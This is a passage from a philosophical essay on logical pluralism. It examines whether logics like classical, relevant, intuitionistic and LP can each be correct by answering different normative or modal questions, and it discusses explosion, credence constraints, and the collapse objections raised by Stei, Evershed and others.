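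Clarke-Doane's objection to line 5 is less conclusive. People can reason about a situation that isn't possible in any sense, as mathematicians do when they suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there is none. But his point about the many senses of possibility creates a problem for anyone who defines metaphysical possibility as the widest kind. He argues that, for any logic except one on which nothing follows from anything, we can apparently ask how things would have been if one of its principles had failed, and so arrive at a wider kind of possibility. Which kind is widest may also depend on the logic used to compare them. A classical logician and a defender of LP could then both accept the modal principle but apply it to different ranges of situations.

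This would not dissolve every dispute. If some contradictions are actually true, as Beall believes, they are possible in every sense of "could have been". Clarke-Doane himself thinks that facts about the physical world can refute some claims of this sort. Priest has described an inconsistent arithmetic in which infinitely many sentences are both true and false, including some that an ordinary computer can check. Suppose a computer confirms that a string of symbols is a proof in classical logic. In infinitely many such cases, someone who held that Priest's arithmetic is true of our world would have to say that a particular physical process both occurred and did not occur.

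## How different logics could answer different questions

Normative and modal bridge principles can give different results for the same sentence. Nobody can sensibly doubt Kaplan's "I am here now" while uttering it, although what it states could have been false. A consequence relation that makes the sentence a logical truth therefore suits a reasoner, while someone asking how things might have been is better served by one that does not. This suggests a way to argue for pluralism without starting from a definition of consequence.

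### An argument for pluralism

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. No definition of logical consequence settles which logic is correct.
2. People can assess a logic instead by what its claims about consequence imply through bridge principles.
3. Normative principles are about what people should believe or infer, and modal principles are about how things could have been. These are different questions.
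4. One relation may give the best answer to the normative question, and another relation the best answer to the modal question.
5. A logic is correct if its relation of consequence gives the best answer to a legitimate question about what follows from what.
6. So two logics may both be correct, although different arguments are valid in them.

Different philosophers hold different parts of this argument. Field holds that no definition settles debates about validity, which *What is Logical Validity?* treats as debates about which constraints to adopt on degrees of belief. Hale argues that logical consequence limits every kind of possibility, which is the modal half of the second premise. Harman insisted that what follows from what is a different question from how people should reason, but he did so to separate logic from reasoning, not to give each its own logic. Restall's position has the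 same form as the fourth premise, but his two questions are about possible worlds and situations.

None of them puts the premises together in this way, so the argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Field urges caution about its conclusion, while Beall and Restall accept it but start from a definition.

The fifth premise is the easiest for a monist to resist. Evershed (2021) reports a stricter test from Susan Haack. Roughly, a logic is correct if formal arguments are valid in it exactly when the ordinary arguments they represent are valid in a sense that belongs to no particular system. If there is only one such sense, two logics that differ on whether an argument is valid cannot both pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the possibility that there is more than one relation of consequence, so that one logic captures validity in one sense and its rival in another.

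Chartier's 2021 dissertation, *A Pragmatic Defense of Logical Pluralism*, comes close to part of the argument. It describes a logic as a formal presentation of a guide to some rational practice. On this view, a correct logic is the right one to use, and there can be several because mathematicians and logicians have different purposes. Chartier's plurality comes from practices, however, not from a difference between belief and possibility.

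Dunn (2024), in *Logical Normativity, The Constitutive Laws of Thought, and Our Form of Life*, finds two questions within the normative side alone. Anne hears that all the foxes in the far west are brown and that El Paso is in the far west. Asked what colour the foxes in El Paso are according to what she has heard, she replies that she has never been there. Lucas believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs are mammals. He knows it follows that Fido is a mammal, but does not believe it. Only Lucas's mistake depends on what he believes, since Anne could work out the answer without believing anything she had heard.

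Dunn explains Anne's mistake by appeal to rules that make deductive reasoning possible, namely modus ponens and the step from "all" to a single instance. These rules apply whichever logical theory a person accepts, so a defender of LP, in which modus ponens is invalid, could still have to use modus ponens to work out what LP implies. On Dunn's account, Lucas's mistake is a failure to respond to evidence, because the logical theory he accepts gives him evidence about what to believe. If Dunn is right, "what should a reasoner do?" is more than one question, and the answers need not come from a single list of valid arguments.

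Kaplan's sentence gives the fourth premise only limited support. The two relations it separates differ over words such as "I", "now" and "actually", but can agree completely about "and", "or" and "not". Extending the argument to the traditional rival logics requires a disputed principle that does well on one question and badly on the other. Explosion is the most promising candidate.

### Explosion and possibility

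Given the modal principle, anyone who accepts explosion must hold that A and not-A could not both be true while B is false. Relevant logicians who think contradictions are impossible agree, so they have no modal objection to explosion.

Dialetheists, who think that some contradictions are true, do object. Let A be the liar sentence and let B be "the moon is made of cheese". According to a dialetheist, the liar and its negation are both true and the moon is not made of cheese. Whatever is actual is possible, so this is a counterexample, and a rule is valid only if all its instances are. The dialetheist may still think that no ordinary sentence, such as "the butler was at home", could be both true and false.

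This disagreement is harder to state than it looks. A classical logician would say, "It is not the case that A and not-A and not-B," but a dialetheist who uses LP accepts this sentence too, because it is a logical truth in LP. When A is both true and false and B is only false, "A and not-A and not-B" is both true and false. Its negation is then also both true and false, so it still counts as true. On every other assignment of values to A and B, the negation is either only true or both true and false, so it counts as true there as well. When A is the liar sentence and B is only false, the dialetheist also accepts "A and not-A and not-B."

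Adding "impossible" does not help, because if the sentence counts as true in every world, the dialetheist can agree that the combination is impossible and add that it is also possible. The two sides differ because the dialetheist accepts that some contradiction is possible and the classical logician rejects this, so describing their dispute about possibility requires mentioning what each accepts and rejects. Here the question about possibility is clear only with help from the question about what to believe, though the third premise treats the two as separate.

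### Explosion and belief

On Field's credence principle, doubt about the conclusion of an obviously valid argument should not exceed the total doubt about its premises. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in the liar sentence and 0.9 in its negation. If explosion is valid, their credence in any sentence B should be at least

0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

They should then be at least 80 per cent confident that the moon is made of cheese, and equally confident that it is not. Field reasons in reverse: because it is rational to have credence 0 in some sentences, a person's credences in A and not-A should never add up to more than 1 in a logic with explosion.

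A dialetheist rejects explosion and keeps both credences, and Field works out what else she should think. Excluded middle is valid in LP, so her credence in "the liar or its negation" should be 1. If the usual rule for "or" holds, her credence in the contradiction "the liar and its negation" should be 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, which is again 0.8. The two figures match because, under explosion, she would have to be at least as confident in every other sentence as she is in the contradiction. Her doubt about the liar is 0.1 but her credence in its negation is 0.9, whereas in classical probability theory the two numbers would be equal.

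In subvaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "bald", it matters whether a contradiction comes as one premise or two. Suppose a man is bald by one reasonable standard and not bald by another. A subvaluationist can allow people to believe that he is bald and also to believe that he is not, with credences that add up to more than 1. But no standard makes him both, so credence in "he is bald and he is not" should be 0. Consistent with Field's principle, anything follows in this logic from the single premise "A and not-A", but not from A and not-A as separate premises, because the logic does not allow inferring "A and B" from A together with B.

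Relevant logicians are a more awkward case. If they think no contradiction is possible, they will normally also think that credences in A and in not-A should not add up to more than 1. When credences meet that condition, the lower limit that explosion places on the credence in B is 0 or less, so every credence in B satisfies it. These relevant logicians therefore accept the same constraint on credences as the classical logician without accepting explosion. This fits Field's suspicion that someone who rejects an inference only for lack of relevance has a merely verbal disagreement with someone who accepts it.

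They can still disagree about what a person with inconsistent beliefs is committed to. Suppose the detective carelessly believes both that the butler was at home all evening and that he was not. Everyone agrees that she should give up at least one of these beliefs. A relevant logician denies that holding both beliefs commits her to the claim that the moon is made of cheese. A classical logician who thinks that people are committed to whatever follows from their beliefs has to say that it does.

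| | Could A and not-A both be true? | May credences in A and in not-A add up to more than 1? | Does believing both commit one to everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logician | no | no | yes |
| Relevant logician | no | no | no |
| Dialetheist | for some A | for some A | no |

Explosion therefore supports pluralism only for people who think contradictions are impossible. They can say that classical logic gives the right answer about possibility and relevant logic the right answer about commitment. Dialetheists cannot say this, because they think explosion fails on both questions. The relevant logician also has to explain what commitment is, because the credences a person ought to have are not enough to show how these two answers differ.

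### Steinberger on explosion

A well-known argument against classical logic starts from the thought that nobody is committed to everything. Steinberger (2016) sets it out in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*. Ordinary people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, and if explosion is valid, every claim follows from them. Yet it is false that these people ought to, or even may, believe any claim they please. So explosion is not a law of logic. Tajer calls this the epistemic argument for paraconsistent logics, the logics without explosion.

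The argument needs a bridge principle that connects what follows to what people ought to believe. On the narrow ought, the detective ought to believe that the moon is made of cheese, which is absurd. But Harman's cases already refute the narrow ought, using rules that paraconsistent logicians accept. On the wide ought, she ought either to believe that the moon is made of cheese or to give up one of her beliefs about the butler. She can comply by giving up a belief, which everyone already thought she should do. Steinberger examines a wide range of other principles and concludes that none makes the argument succeed.

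The preface paradox looks like a problem for this reply, but the trouble comes from the wide ought, and relevant logic does not help much. The writer of the aardvark book has inconsistent beliefs, but there is no particular belief that she ought to give up. In classical logic, the wide ought seems to leave her with a choice between abandoning a well-supported claim and believing everything. In relevant logic, the claim that everything in the book is true still follows from her separate claims, so the wide ought still requires her to give up one of them or believe what she sensibly denies.

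Explosion has no bad effect on a reasoner who has credences. Suppose she has credence 0.99 in each of a hundred claims and is certain that at least one of them is false. These 101 premises are inconsistent, so classically they entail any claim B. Her credence in B should then be at least 99 + 1 − 100 = 0, which every credence already is.

Opinions differ on how much Steinberger has shown. *Explosion and reasoning* remarks that the argument is often stated briefly, as though it were obviously sound, and credits Steinberger with showing that nothing about it is obvious. Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, contends that Steinberger's criticisms fail against one formulation of the argument. Pinder's defence of that formulation is available to those who deny that any contradiction is true, so it suits relevant logicians better than dialetheists.

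One way to avoid the wide-scope reply is to start from reasons, since people cannot get rid of evidence by changing their minds. One witness tells a detective that the butler was at home, and another says he was out. She has some reason to believe each claim. If having reason to believe the premises of a valid argument gave her reason to believe its conclusion, explosion would give her some reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. That is hard to accept, even if the reason is very weak.

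But this principle causes trouble even without explosion. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, there is good reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These thousand claims, together with the fact that there are no other tickets, entail that no ticket will win, which nobody has any reason to believe. A classical logician can therefore blame the principle again, and say that having a reason for each premise does not always give someone a reason for what follows from the premises together.

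Invalidity principles do not make the argument work either. They forbid deducing a conclusion that does not follow, so if explosion is invalid, the detective ought not to deduce anything about the moon from her beliefs about the butler. If explosion is valid, they neither forbid nor recommend the deduction. A classical logician can add that the deduction is a bad idea because the detective should not have held both beliefs.

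### Why a bridge principle cannot choose a logic

The fourth premise of the argument for pluralism refers to the relation that best answers a question. Satisfying the relevant bridge principle, a natural standard for a good answer, doesn't single out the best relation, because for every relation that satisfies the principle there are weaker ones that satisfy it too.

Most bridge principles have the form "if an argument is valid, it has property X". On the modal principle, an argument has X if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. On Field's principle, it has X if doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the total doubt about the premises. A logic satisfies a bridge principle of this form if every argument valid in the logic has X. Let M be a weaker logic than L, meaning that every argument valid in M is also valid in L, but not the other way round.

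1. L satisfies the principle, so every argument valid in L has X.
2. Every argument valid in M is valid in L.
3. So every argument valid in M has X, and M satisfies the principle.

The weakest consequence relation is the empty one, on which nothing follows from anything. It satisfies every principle of the form "every valid argument has X", because no valid argument exists that could lack X. Similarly, a club whose members must all be over 18 can't break that rule by having too few members.

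Intuitionistic logic, K3 and LP are each weaker than classical logic in the language of "and", "or" and "not". If classical logic satisfies the modal principle, so do the other three, and the principle gives no reason to prefer classical logic as the answer to the modal question. A conditional bridge principle can show that a logic is too strong, since one argument that the logic counts as valid but that lacks the required property is enough, but it cannot show that a logic is too weak. For example, a dialetheist can use the modal principle against classical logic, but a classical logician cannot use it against LP.

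The proof relies on X being a property that each argument has or lacks regardless of which other arguments are valid. Several remedies are possible, some of which drop this condition.

### Taking the largest relation

For any property X, the largest relation that satisfies the bridge principle is the one on which an argument is valid if and only if it has X. Choosing that relation amounts to replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the principle. Field suggests something similar for credences. If an argument is valid exactly when certain constraints on credences hold, one can recover a logic from the acceptable credences.

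One of the first things to recover is transitivity, the property that valid steps chain together. Suppose B follows from A and C follows from B. Then credence in B should be at least as high as credence in A, and credence in C at least as high as credence in B. So credence in C should be at least as high as credence in A, and by the "only if" half of the principle linking consequence to credence, C follows from A.

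Deriving contraction takes an extra step. Suppose that B follows from two uses of A. With credence 0.9 in A, credence in B should be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, but if B followed from a single use of A, it should be at least 0.9. Field therefore applies the principle to conditional credences as well. Supposing A, credence in A is 1, so credence in B should be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Anyone with credence 0.9 in A who is certain of B supposing A should have credence of at least 0.9 in B. The same reasoning works for any other credence in A, so B follows from one use of A.

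This remedy states a necessary and sufficient condition for validity, which is close to a definition, though Field can reply that it still does not say what "valid" means. Rival logicians also disagree about which credences are acceptable. The largest relation includes explosion if a person's credences in A and in not-A may never add up to more than 1, but not if they may add up to 1.8. The remedy therefore selects a logic only for people who have already settled which credences are acceptable, though it does show rival logicians exactly what their disagreement about logic amounts to.

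The result also depends on what "ought" means. Field mentions a sense in which people ought not to believe anything false, and says that a bridge principle using it is too weak to be interesting. If the principle were an "if and only if", it would wrongly make every argument with a false premise valid. For example, nobody ought, in this sense, to believe that the moon is made of cheese, so nobody ought to believe it without also believing that 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from the first claim to the second would therefore be valid.

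The largest relation that satisfies the modal principle includes the step from "this is water" to "this is H2O". If mathematical truths are necessary, it also includes the step from "grass is green" to every theorem of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that metaphysical necessity may be too coarse to determine logical consequence. It considers using conceptual necessity instead, because nothing in the concept of water guarantees that water is H2O. This would exclude the step to "this is H2O", but Quine's objection about truths of meaning applies to conceptual necessity.

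Clarke-Doane takes the idea of a strongest logic to its limit with what he calls the Spinoza logic. In this logic, an argument is valid as long as it does not have true premises and a false conclusion, so every truth is valid and follows from anything. He also thinks that which logic is strongest may depend on the logic used to compare them, and that the same is true of which kind of possibility is widest.

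### Adding an invalidity principle

An invalidity principle makes it possible to show that a logic is too weak. If the empty relation were correct, the principle would imply that nobody ought to deduce anything, not even "the butler did it" from "the butler did it and the gardener helped".

Together, the two kinds of principle limit which arguments can count as valid. Suppose that if an argument is valid, one ought not to believe its premises while disbelieving its conclusion, and that if it is invalid, one ought not to deduce its conclusion from its premises. Then the valid arguments must include every argument that people may properly use in deduction, and only arguments whose premises one ought not to believe while disbelieving the conclusion. If the same arguments meet both conditions, exactly one logic satisfies the two principles. If all proper deductions meet the condition on beliefs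 and some other arguments do too, more than one logic can satisfy both principles. If some proper deductions fail the condition on beliefs, no logic satisfies both.

For a relevant logician who thinks that contradictions are impossible, the two principles don't settle whether explosion, the inference from A and not-A to any B, is valid. It could be valid, because one ought not to believe both A and not-A, and so ought not to believe both while disbelieving B. It could also be invalid, because one ought not to deduce B from A and not-A. This relevant logician has to admit that, as far as explosion is concerned, classical logic does no worse than relevant logic on the two principles.

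The remedy also makes the two questions harder to compare, because it works only for the normative one. The modal counterpart would be that if B does not follow from A, then A could have been true while B was false. "This is water" and "this is H2O" are a counterexample unless the inference from one to the other is logically valid, since the first could not have been true while the second was false. So a pair of principles can be used to find a logic for reasoning, but there is still only an upper limit on the logic for possibility.

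### Requiring formality or transitivity

Beall and Restall require that arguments be valid in virtue of their form, which excludes the inference from "this is water" to "this is H2O". This requirement shrinks the largest consequence relation that qualifies, but it does not rule out small ones, since even the empty relation meets it trivially. Formality can therefore select a logic only if we also choose the largest qualifying relation.

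Identifying the strongest logic requires a list of logical words. Clarke-Doane asks whether the list should include identity or "there are infinitely many", and points out that the strongest logic becomes stronger with every addition. If the choice of words is a matter of convenience, as Field and Williamson think, each choice gives a different strongest logic. But these logics are not rivals, since someone who studies only "and", "or" and "not" does not contradict someone who also studies "all" and "some".

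Transitivity does not exclude the empty relation either, because a relation with no valid arguments has none to chain together. If we also require that A always follows from A, the weakest relation is the one on which a conclusion follows only from premises that include it, which is little more useful than the empty relation.

Requiring transitivity also means taking a side in the dispute over explosion. The usual derivation of explosion chains the step from A to "A or B" with disjunctive syllogism, so someone might accept both steps and reject explosion by refusing to chain them. Field's credence principle rules out this position, because its limits on credence combine when the steps are chained. A principle about which conclusions people may deduce, or about what their beliefs commit them to, allows it.

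Suppose that disjunctive syllogism and the step from A to "A or B" both have the property the bridge principle requires, and that explosion does not. The largest relation that satisfies the principle is then not transitive, so anyone who insists on transitivity has to give up one of the two steps. Giving up disjunctive syllogism leads towards relevant logic or LP. Giving up the step from A to "A or B" leads to a different logic, which can keep disjunctive syllogism. Adding the missing step to either logic would bring explosion back. There is therefore no single largest transitive relation that satisfies the principle, and the two logics satisfy it equally well even though they answer the same question.

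## The objection that one logic does all the guiding

Suppose that two correct logics disagree about some arguments, and that logical consequence guides belief. A pluralist like Restall thinks that classical and relevant logic are both correct, but disjunctive syllogism is valid in classical logic and not in relevant logic. Now take a detective who knows that the butler or the gardener did it, and that the butler did not. Should she believe that the gardener did it?

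Critics argue that any good account of how someone should reason when the logics disagree lets only one of them guide her. Philosophers call this the collapse argument, because pluralism would then collapse into monism.

### Williamson, Priest and Read

*Rivalry, Normativity, and the Collapse of Logical Pluralism* (Stei 2017) traces the worry to a 1988 paper by Williamson. If classical and intuitionistic consequence are both legitimate, and a claim follows from someone's beliefs classically but not intuitionistically, should that person accept it?

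Priest put a similar question to Beall and Restall. Suppose we are reasoning about a situation that belongs to two classes of cases, and an inference is valid over one class but not over the other. Suppose we also know that the inference's premises hold in this situation. Either we are entitled to accept the conclusion or we are not, and Priest thinks "there can be no pluralism about this".

The detective is reasoning about the actual world, which Restall takes to be consistent, so disjunctive syllogism cannot fail there and she can conclude that the gardener did it. The same reasoning applies to every other classically valid argument. Classical logic is the strongest of Beall and Restall's logics, so it seems she can always use it and ignore the rest.

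Stephen Read adds that this makes classical logic the better account of validity if the central question of logic is what follows from what. Someone who uses classical logic can conclude that the gardener did it, while someone who uses relevant logic can't conclude whether the gardener did it or not.

Beall and Restall answered Priest that the detective is classically but not relevantly entitled to the conclusion. Stei objects that she can know the conclusion, since she knows the premises and has competently deduced it from them. Knowledge is stronger than entitlement, so it would be odd if she knew that the gardener did it but was in some sense not entitled to believe it. Beall and Restall also remarked that relevant inferences are better in one respect, because the conclusion really comes from the premises. A classical monist can agree, just as a classical mathematician can agree that a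 constructive proof contains more information than other proofs.

Read also has a version of the objection for logics that contradict each other. Abelian logic is not a weaker version of classical logic, because it has theorems that classical logic rejects, such as "if (if (if A then B) then B), then A". Let A be the false sentence "the butler did it" and B the true sentence "the gardener did it". Classically, "if (if A then B) then B" is true because B is true, so the whole sentence is false because A is false. A pluralist who accepted both logics would have to accept this sentence and its negation, and in classical logic everything follows from that. Beall and Restall can exclude Abelian logic on the ground that its valid arguments do not preserve truth in every possible world. Stei thinks that this reply helps the critic, because it makes agreement with classical reasoning the test of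 a correct logic.

The argument runs differently for dialetheists. Beall, who thinks disjunctive syllogism sometimes fails in the actual world, can still count classical logic as one legitimate way of making consequence precise, although the actual world is not among its cases. Rosanna Keefe doubts that such a logic could have any bearing on reasoning, and Stei agrees. If the premises of a classically valid argument may be true while its conclusion is not, someone can accept the premises and reject the conclusion without making a mistake. So on Beall's view classical logic does not guide reasoning, while on Restall's it seems to be the only guide needed.

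### The general form

None of this depends on Beall and Restall's definition of validity in terms of cases. According to Stei, the argument applies to any pluralism that meets three conditions:

1. At least two correct logics have different consequence relations for the same language.
2. Within some area where both logics apply, they disagree about whether to accept the conclusion of a particular argument.
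3. Logical consequence is normative.

The no-disbelief principle, which is part of Beall and Restall's own account, is enough for the third condition. Disjunctive syllogism is classically valid and the detective accepts its premises, so she ought not to reject the gardener's guilt. The rule's invalidity in relevant logic makes no difference, because the principle concerns only valid arguments. She therefore complies with both logics by doing what she would do if classical logic were the only correct one.

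She can avoid rejecting the conclusion either by believing it or by suspending judgement. If she always suspends judgement when the correct logics disagree, she will draw only the conclusions that follow in all of them. The table shows how both policies apply to Beall and Restall's three logics.

| Argument | Classical | Relevant | Intuitionistic | Valid in at least one | Valid in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
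| A or B, not-A; so B | valid | invalid | valid | yes | no |
| not-not-A; so A | valid | valid | invalid | yes | no |
| A; so B or not-B | valid | invalid | invalid | yes | no |
| A and B; so A | valid | valid | valid | yes | yes |

A pluralist who believes a conclusion whenever it follows in at least one of the logics reasons classically, and so sides with the classical logician in every dispute. One who believes it only when it follows in all of them reasons by a logic weaker than any of the three, and so sides with whoever objects. Steinberger (2019), in *Logical pluralism and logical normativity*, argues that pluralism collapses into monism about either the strongest or the weakest admissible logic, at least if its appeal lies in defusing disputes between rival logicians. A pluralist could also believe some disputed conclusions and suspend judgement on others, but they would need a further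 standard for telling them apart, and that standard would then be what guides their reasoning.

Removing classical logic from the list does not help the pluralist much. In intuitionistic logic, "not-not-(B or not-B)" follows from any premise. In relevant logic, "B or not-B" follows from "not-not-(B or not-B)". Someone who uses both logics in turn can therefore infer "B or not-B" from any premise. That inference is valid in classical logic but not in intuitionistic or relevant logic.

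The no-disbelief principle may, however, be too weak to show that only classical logic guides reasoning. To reject the gardener's guilt is normally to believe that the gardener did not do it. The detective would then believe that neither suspect did it and also that one of them did. Relevant logic also derives this contradiction, since "not-(A or B)" follows relevantly from not-A and not-B. A relevant logician who thinks that no contradiction is true can therefore criticize her without using disjunctive syllogism. The two logics differ only over whether she may leave open whether the gardener did it. The argument for a collapse into classical logic thus needs either a principle that requires belief or a kind of rejection that does not involve believing the negation.

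### Evershed's contradiction

Stei's argument leaves pluralism consistent, if rather useless to someone deciding what to believe. Evershed argues that many kinds of pluralism lead to a contradiction. The argument uses three principles:

- **Validity:** the wide ought holds for every correct logic.
- **Invalidity:** the invalidity bridge principle, which forbids deducing what does not follow, also holds for every correct logic.
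- **Transmission:** if one ought to believe something, and a method is a reliable way for one to come to believe it, then one may use that method.

Evershed restricts the validity principle to simple arguments whose conclusions interest the reasoner, so clutter and remote theorems are not a problem. Suppose the detective's evidence is so good that she ought to believe both premises.

1. Disjunctive syllogism is valid in classical logic, which is correct. By the validity principle, she ought to believe that the gardener did it.
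2. She reasons well, so deducing this from the premises is a reliable way for her to come to believe it.
3. By transmission, she may deduce it from the premises.
4. Disjunctive syllogism is invalid in relevant logic, which is also correct. By the invalidity principle, she ought not to deduce it from the premises.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the two logics cannot both be correct. Suspending judgement does not help, because line 1 requires belief.

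The argument applies only to views on which two logics cover the same inference and only one of them makes it valid. It does not apply to Michael Lynch's pluralism, because he thinks that classical logic is correct for whatever exists independently of minds and intuitionistic logic for whatever does not, so only one of them covers any given inference. Evershed thinks that it does apply to the views of Beall and Restall, Field and Achille Varzi. Varzi holds that any word can count as logical. The step from "Guinness is fluffy" to "something is fluffy" is valid if "something" counts as logical and invalid if it does not. So on Varzi's view, people both may and may not make this inference.

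The Guinness example casts doubt on the invalidity principle, though. As Stei notes, most philosophers accept logics that differ only in which words they treat as logical, and nobody should conclude from this that it is wrong to infer that something is fluffy. The principle must be restricted to logics that treat the same words as logical. Beall and Restall's logics do, so the restricted principle is still a problem for them.

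Evershed considers five replies, one of which is to distinguish two kinds of permission, so that the detective is classically permitted and relevantly forbidden to make the deduction. Evershed compares this with the preface paradox. Nobody solves that paradox by saying that the author deductively ought to believe that her book is free of mistakes and inductively ought not to. Deduction and induction differ more than two kinds of deduction do, so distinguishing two kinds of deductive permission should help even less. The distinction would also leave reasoners in a dilemma whenever the logics disagreed.

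Another reply distinguishes two methods, so that a reasoner may reach the conclusion by classical deduction but not by relevant deduction. The pluralist must then explain what makes a deduction classical or relevant. The natural answer is that it depends on which rules the reasoner intends to follow. But Max, who inferred from Aeschylus's death that an eagle had dropped a tortoise on his head, has probably never heard of any of these logics. He therefore cannot intend to follow one, and on this account he broke no logical rule.

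A pluralist might also say that "or" and "not" mean different things in the two logics, so that the detective may deduce the conclusion from one pair of premises but not from the other. Beall and Restall reject this, as does Field. Evershed, following Williamson, adds that logicians intend to use these words as the rest of their community does, so they mean the same thing by them even if they have different theories of when sentences containing them are true.

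The most radical reply is to accept the contradiction and deny that it refutes pluralism, since in some paraconsistent logics one cannot reject an assumption merely because it leads to a contradiction. Evershed answers that most pluralists are not dialetheists and will not want contradictory obligations. Even a dialetheist can safely reject such an assumption as long as the premises involved are not themselves both true and false, and nothing suggests that these are.

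The remaining reply is that the principles hold for only some correct logics. Evershed answers that they would have to hold for at most one, which would then have a strong claim to be the one true logic. Someone who thinks different logics answer different questions will not accept this, because on that view a logic can be correct because it answers the question about possibility correctly.

A pluralist can also weaken the invalidity principle to forbid only deductions that are invalid in every correct logic. This removes the contradiction, but the strongest logic then determines which deductions people may make.

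### Letting the context decide

Colin Caret thinks the critics' question is incomplete. As Stei explains the view, the context of a conversation determines which relation "valid" stands for. It might stand for classical validity when detectives discuss a case, and for relevant validity in a seminar on relevance. Real conversations always have a context, so the two logics never give conflicting answers in the same conversation.

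Stei regards this as an alternative to pluralism because only one logic meets the relevant standard in any one context, so the logics are not equally good there. The view also implies that people who apply "valid" in different contexts don't disagree, a problem that contextualists about other words face too.

It is also unclear how a change in the meaning of "valid" could affect what the detective ought to believe. People in the seminar who discuss her reasoning cannot truly call it "valid", but she still knows the premises, and her evidence is no worse than it was at the police station. To block the collapse argument, a contextualist would have to say that "ought" varies with the context as well. For anyone who thinks that disputes about logic are disputes about bridge principles, the variation in "ought" is the important part of this proposal, and it needs its own defence.

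### Reasons and the basis of a belief

Blake-Turner (2021), in *Reasons, basing, and the normative collapse of logical pluralism*, accepts that every logic bears on reasoning but questions how critics have understood this claim. The critics consider only what people are obliged or entitled to believe. On that understanding, relevant logic adds nothing even when it agrees with classical logic, because it duplicates an obligation people already have.

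People also have reasons that fall short of obligations. Someone who has promised to go to a party and then wins a ticket to a Beyoncé concert that night still ought to go to the party. But the ticket is a reason not to, and it makes some regret appropriate. Blake-Turner suggests that the logics a pluralist accepts provide such reasons.

These reasons concern what a belief is based on, as well as which beliefs go together. Someone who believes A and "if A then B" might come to believe B by reasoning or because of a bump on the head. Either way, they end up with the same beliefs and satisfy the no-disbelief principle equally well, but only reasoning gives their belief in B a good basis. Blake-Turner therefore proposes two principles. If an argument is valid in a correct logic, anyone who believes its premises has a reason to base a belief in its conclusion on them. If it is invalid in a correct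 logic, one has a reason not to.

Relevant logic then makes a difference. The argument from "the butler did not do it" to "it will snow tomorrow or it will not" is classically valid, so the detective ought not to accept the premise and reject the conclusion. But the argument is relevantly invalid, so she has a reason not to base her belief about the snow on her belief about the butler. That seems right, because the butler has nothing to do with the weather.

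Disjunctive syllogism is a harder case for Blake-Turner's reply. The detective's premises are plainly relevant to the gardener's guilt, and it is hard to think of a better basis for believing in it. Someone who knows that her situation is consistent has no obvious reason to avoid the inference just because the rule fails in inconsistent situations or is used to derive explosion. So the reply works best for arguments whose premises are irrelevant to their conclusions.

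Blake-Turner acknowledges that the principles have some odd results. Since A follows from A, everyone has a reason to base each belief on itself or give it up, which Blake-Turner treats as a drawback of idealization. The reason against an invalid inference is also easy to avoid. A detective who accepts the conditional "if the butler or the gardener did it and the butler did not, then the gardener did" can add it as a premise and use modus ponens, which is relevantly valid.

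A critic could insist that only obligations and entitlements count. Blake-Turner replies that the critic would have to argue for this, and that Read's claim about the central question of logic is not enough. Priest, who also presses the collapse argument, thinks we analyse reasoning to find out which premises support which conclusions, and support may require more than preserving truth. Blake-Turner's reply fits the view that bridge principles are what logicians should argue about, because it changes those principles without assuming anything further about what "valid" means.

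### Epistemic goals in place of norms

If the trouble comes from combining several logics with the claim that logic is normative, a pluralist could drop that claim. Blake-Turner and Russell (2018), in *Logical pluralism without the normativity*, argue that logic only describes which arguments preserve truth, and that it affects what people ought to believe the same way physics does. Force equals mass times acceleration, so anyone who believes that the force on an object is 24 newtons should not believe that its mass times its acceleration is some other amount. The "should" comes from a general norm against believing falsehoods, so the physical law does not have to be normative.

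They also apply this to bridge principles. If a principle about belief followed from claims about consequence alone, those claims would have to be normative, since a normative conclusion requires a normative premise. Otherwise the principle depends on some further norm, and looking for bridge principles makes as much sense for physics as for logic. One can accept this and still hold that rival logicians disagree about what people should believe, but then logic has no more of a special role in reasoning than Harman thought.

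Pluralists who drop the requirement of normativity need something in its place, because Beall and Restall use it to exclude the trivial logic, in which everything follows from everything. Blake-Turner and Russell instead admit a logic only if it is among those best suited to some epistemic goal, such as truth, relevance or demonstrability. They call this view telic pluralism. Someone who remarks that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false while friends are choosing an ice cream achieves truth, but not relevance or demonstrability.

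Suppose someone knows not-not-P and does not believe P. If her goal is simply to preserve truth, classical logic suits it best and she has made a mistake. If her goal is to preserve truth in a way she can demonstrate constructively, intuitionistic logic suits it best, and Blake-Turner and Russell say she has made no mistake, because nothing pressures her to believe P.

Stei (2019) replies in *Non-Normative Logical Pluralism and the Revenge of the Normativity Objection* that a general norm against accepting untruths is enough to revive the collapse argument. According to classical logic, it cannot all be true that the butler or the gardener did it, that the butler did not, and that the gardener did not. The detective therefore ought not to accept all three claims under this norm, whether or not logic is itself normative. Having a particular goal, such as finding out who committed a murder,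 would not allow her to believe something false either.

Stei also argues that she has no good reason to suspend judgement. If two informants never give false information, and one says that something is so while the other does not mention it, the sensible response is to believe the first. Similarly, the person who knows not-not-P and accepts classical logic as correct is in a position to know P. If nothing puts pressure on her to believe P, she could say "P, but I don't believe it", which seems self-defeating.

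The norm against accepting untruths supports Stei's conclusion less than he suggests. He says that classical logic explains why nobody should accept both not-not-P and not-P, but the two also contradict each other in intuitionistic logic, so an intuitionist can explain this equally well. Any requirement to believe P as well has to come from a stronger norm, such as Stei's rough suggestion that people must accept what they know to be true. The informants and the self-defeating remark are better evidence for his conclusion because they bear directly on whether suspending judgement makes sense.

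In *Pluralismo Télico Puro*, Bavosa Castro and Bezerra (2025) accept much of Stei's criticism and add another. They argue that the norm "believe what is true and reject what is false" is classical because it assumes every sentence is either true or false, leaving out gaps (neither) and gluts (both). Telic pluralists therefore accept many logics but judge belief by a standard that suits only one. Bavosa Castro and Bezerra propose a separate epistemic norm for each logic, chosen to fit its goals and interpretation.

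For intuitionistic logic, they suggest that if a sentence has no constructive proof, one may believe neither it nor its negation. For relevant logic, they suggest that if a sentence is both true and false, one may believe both it and its negation. They allow that other norms might fit the same logics.

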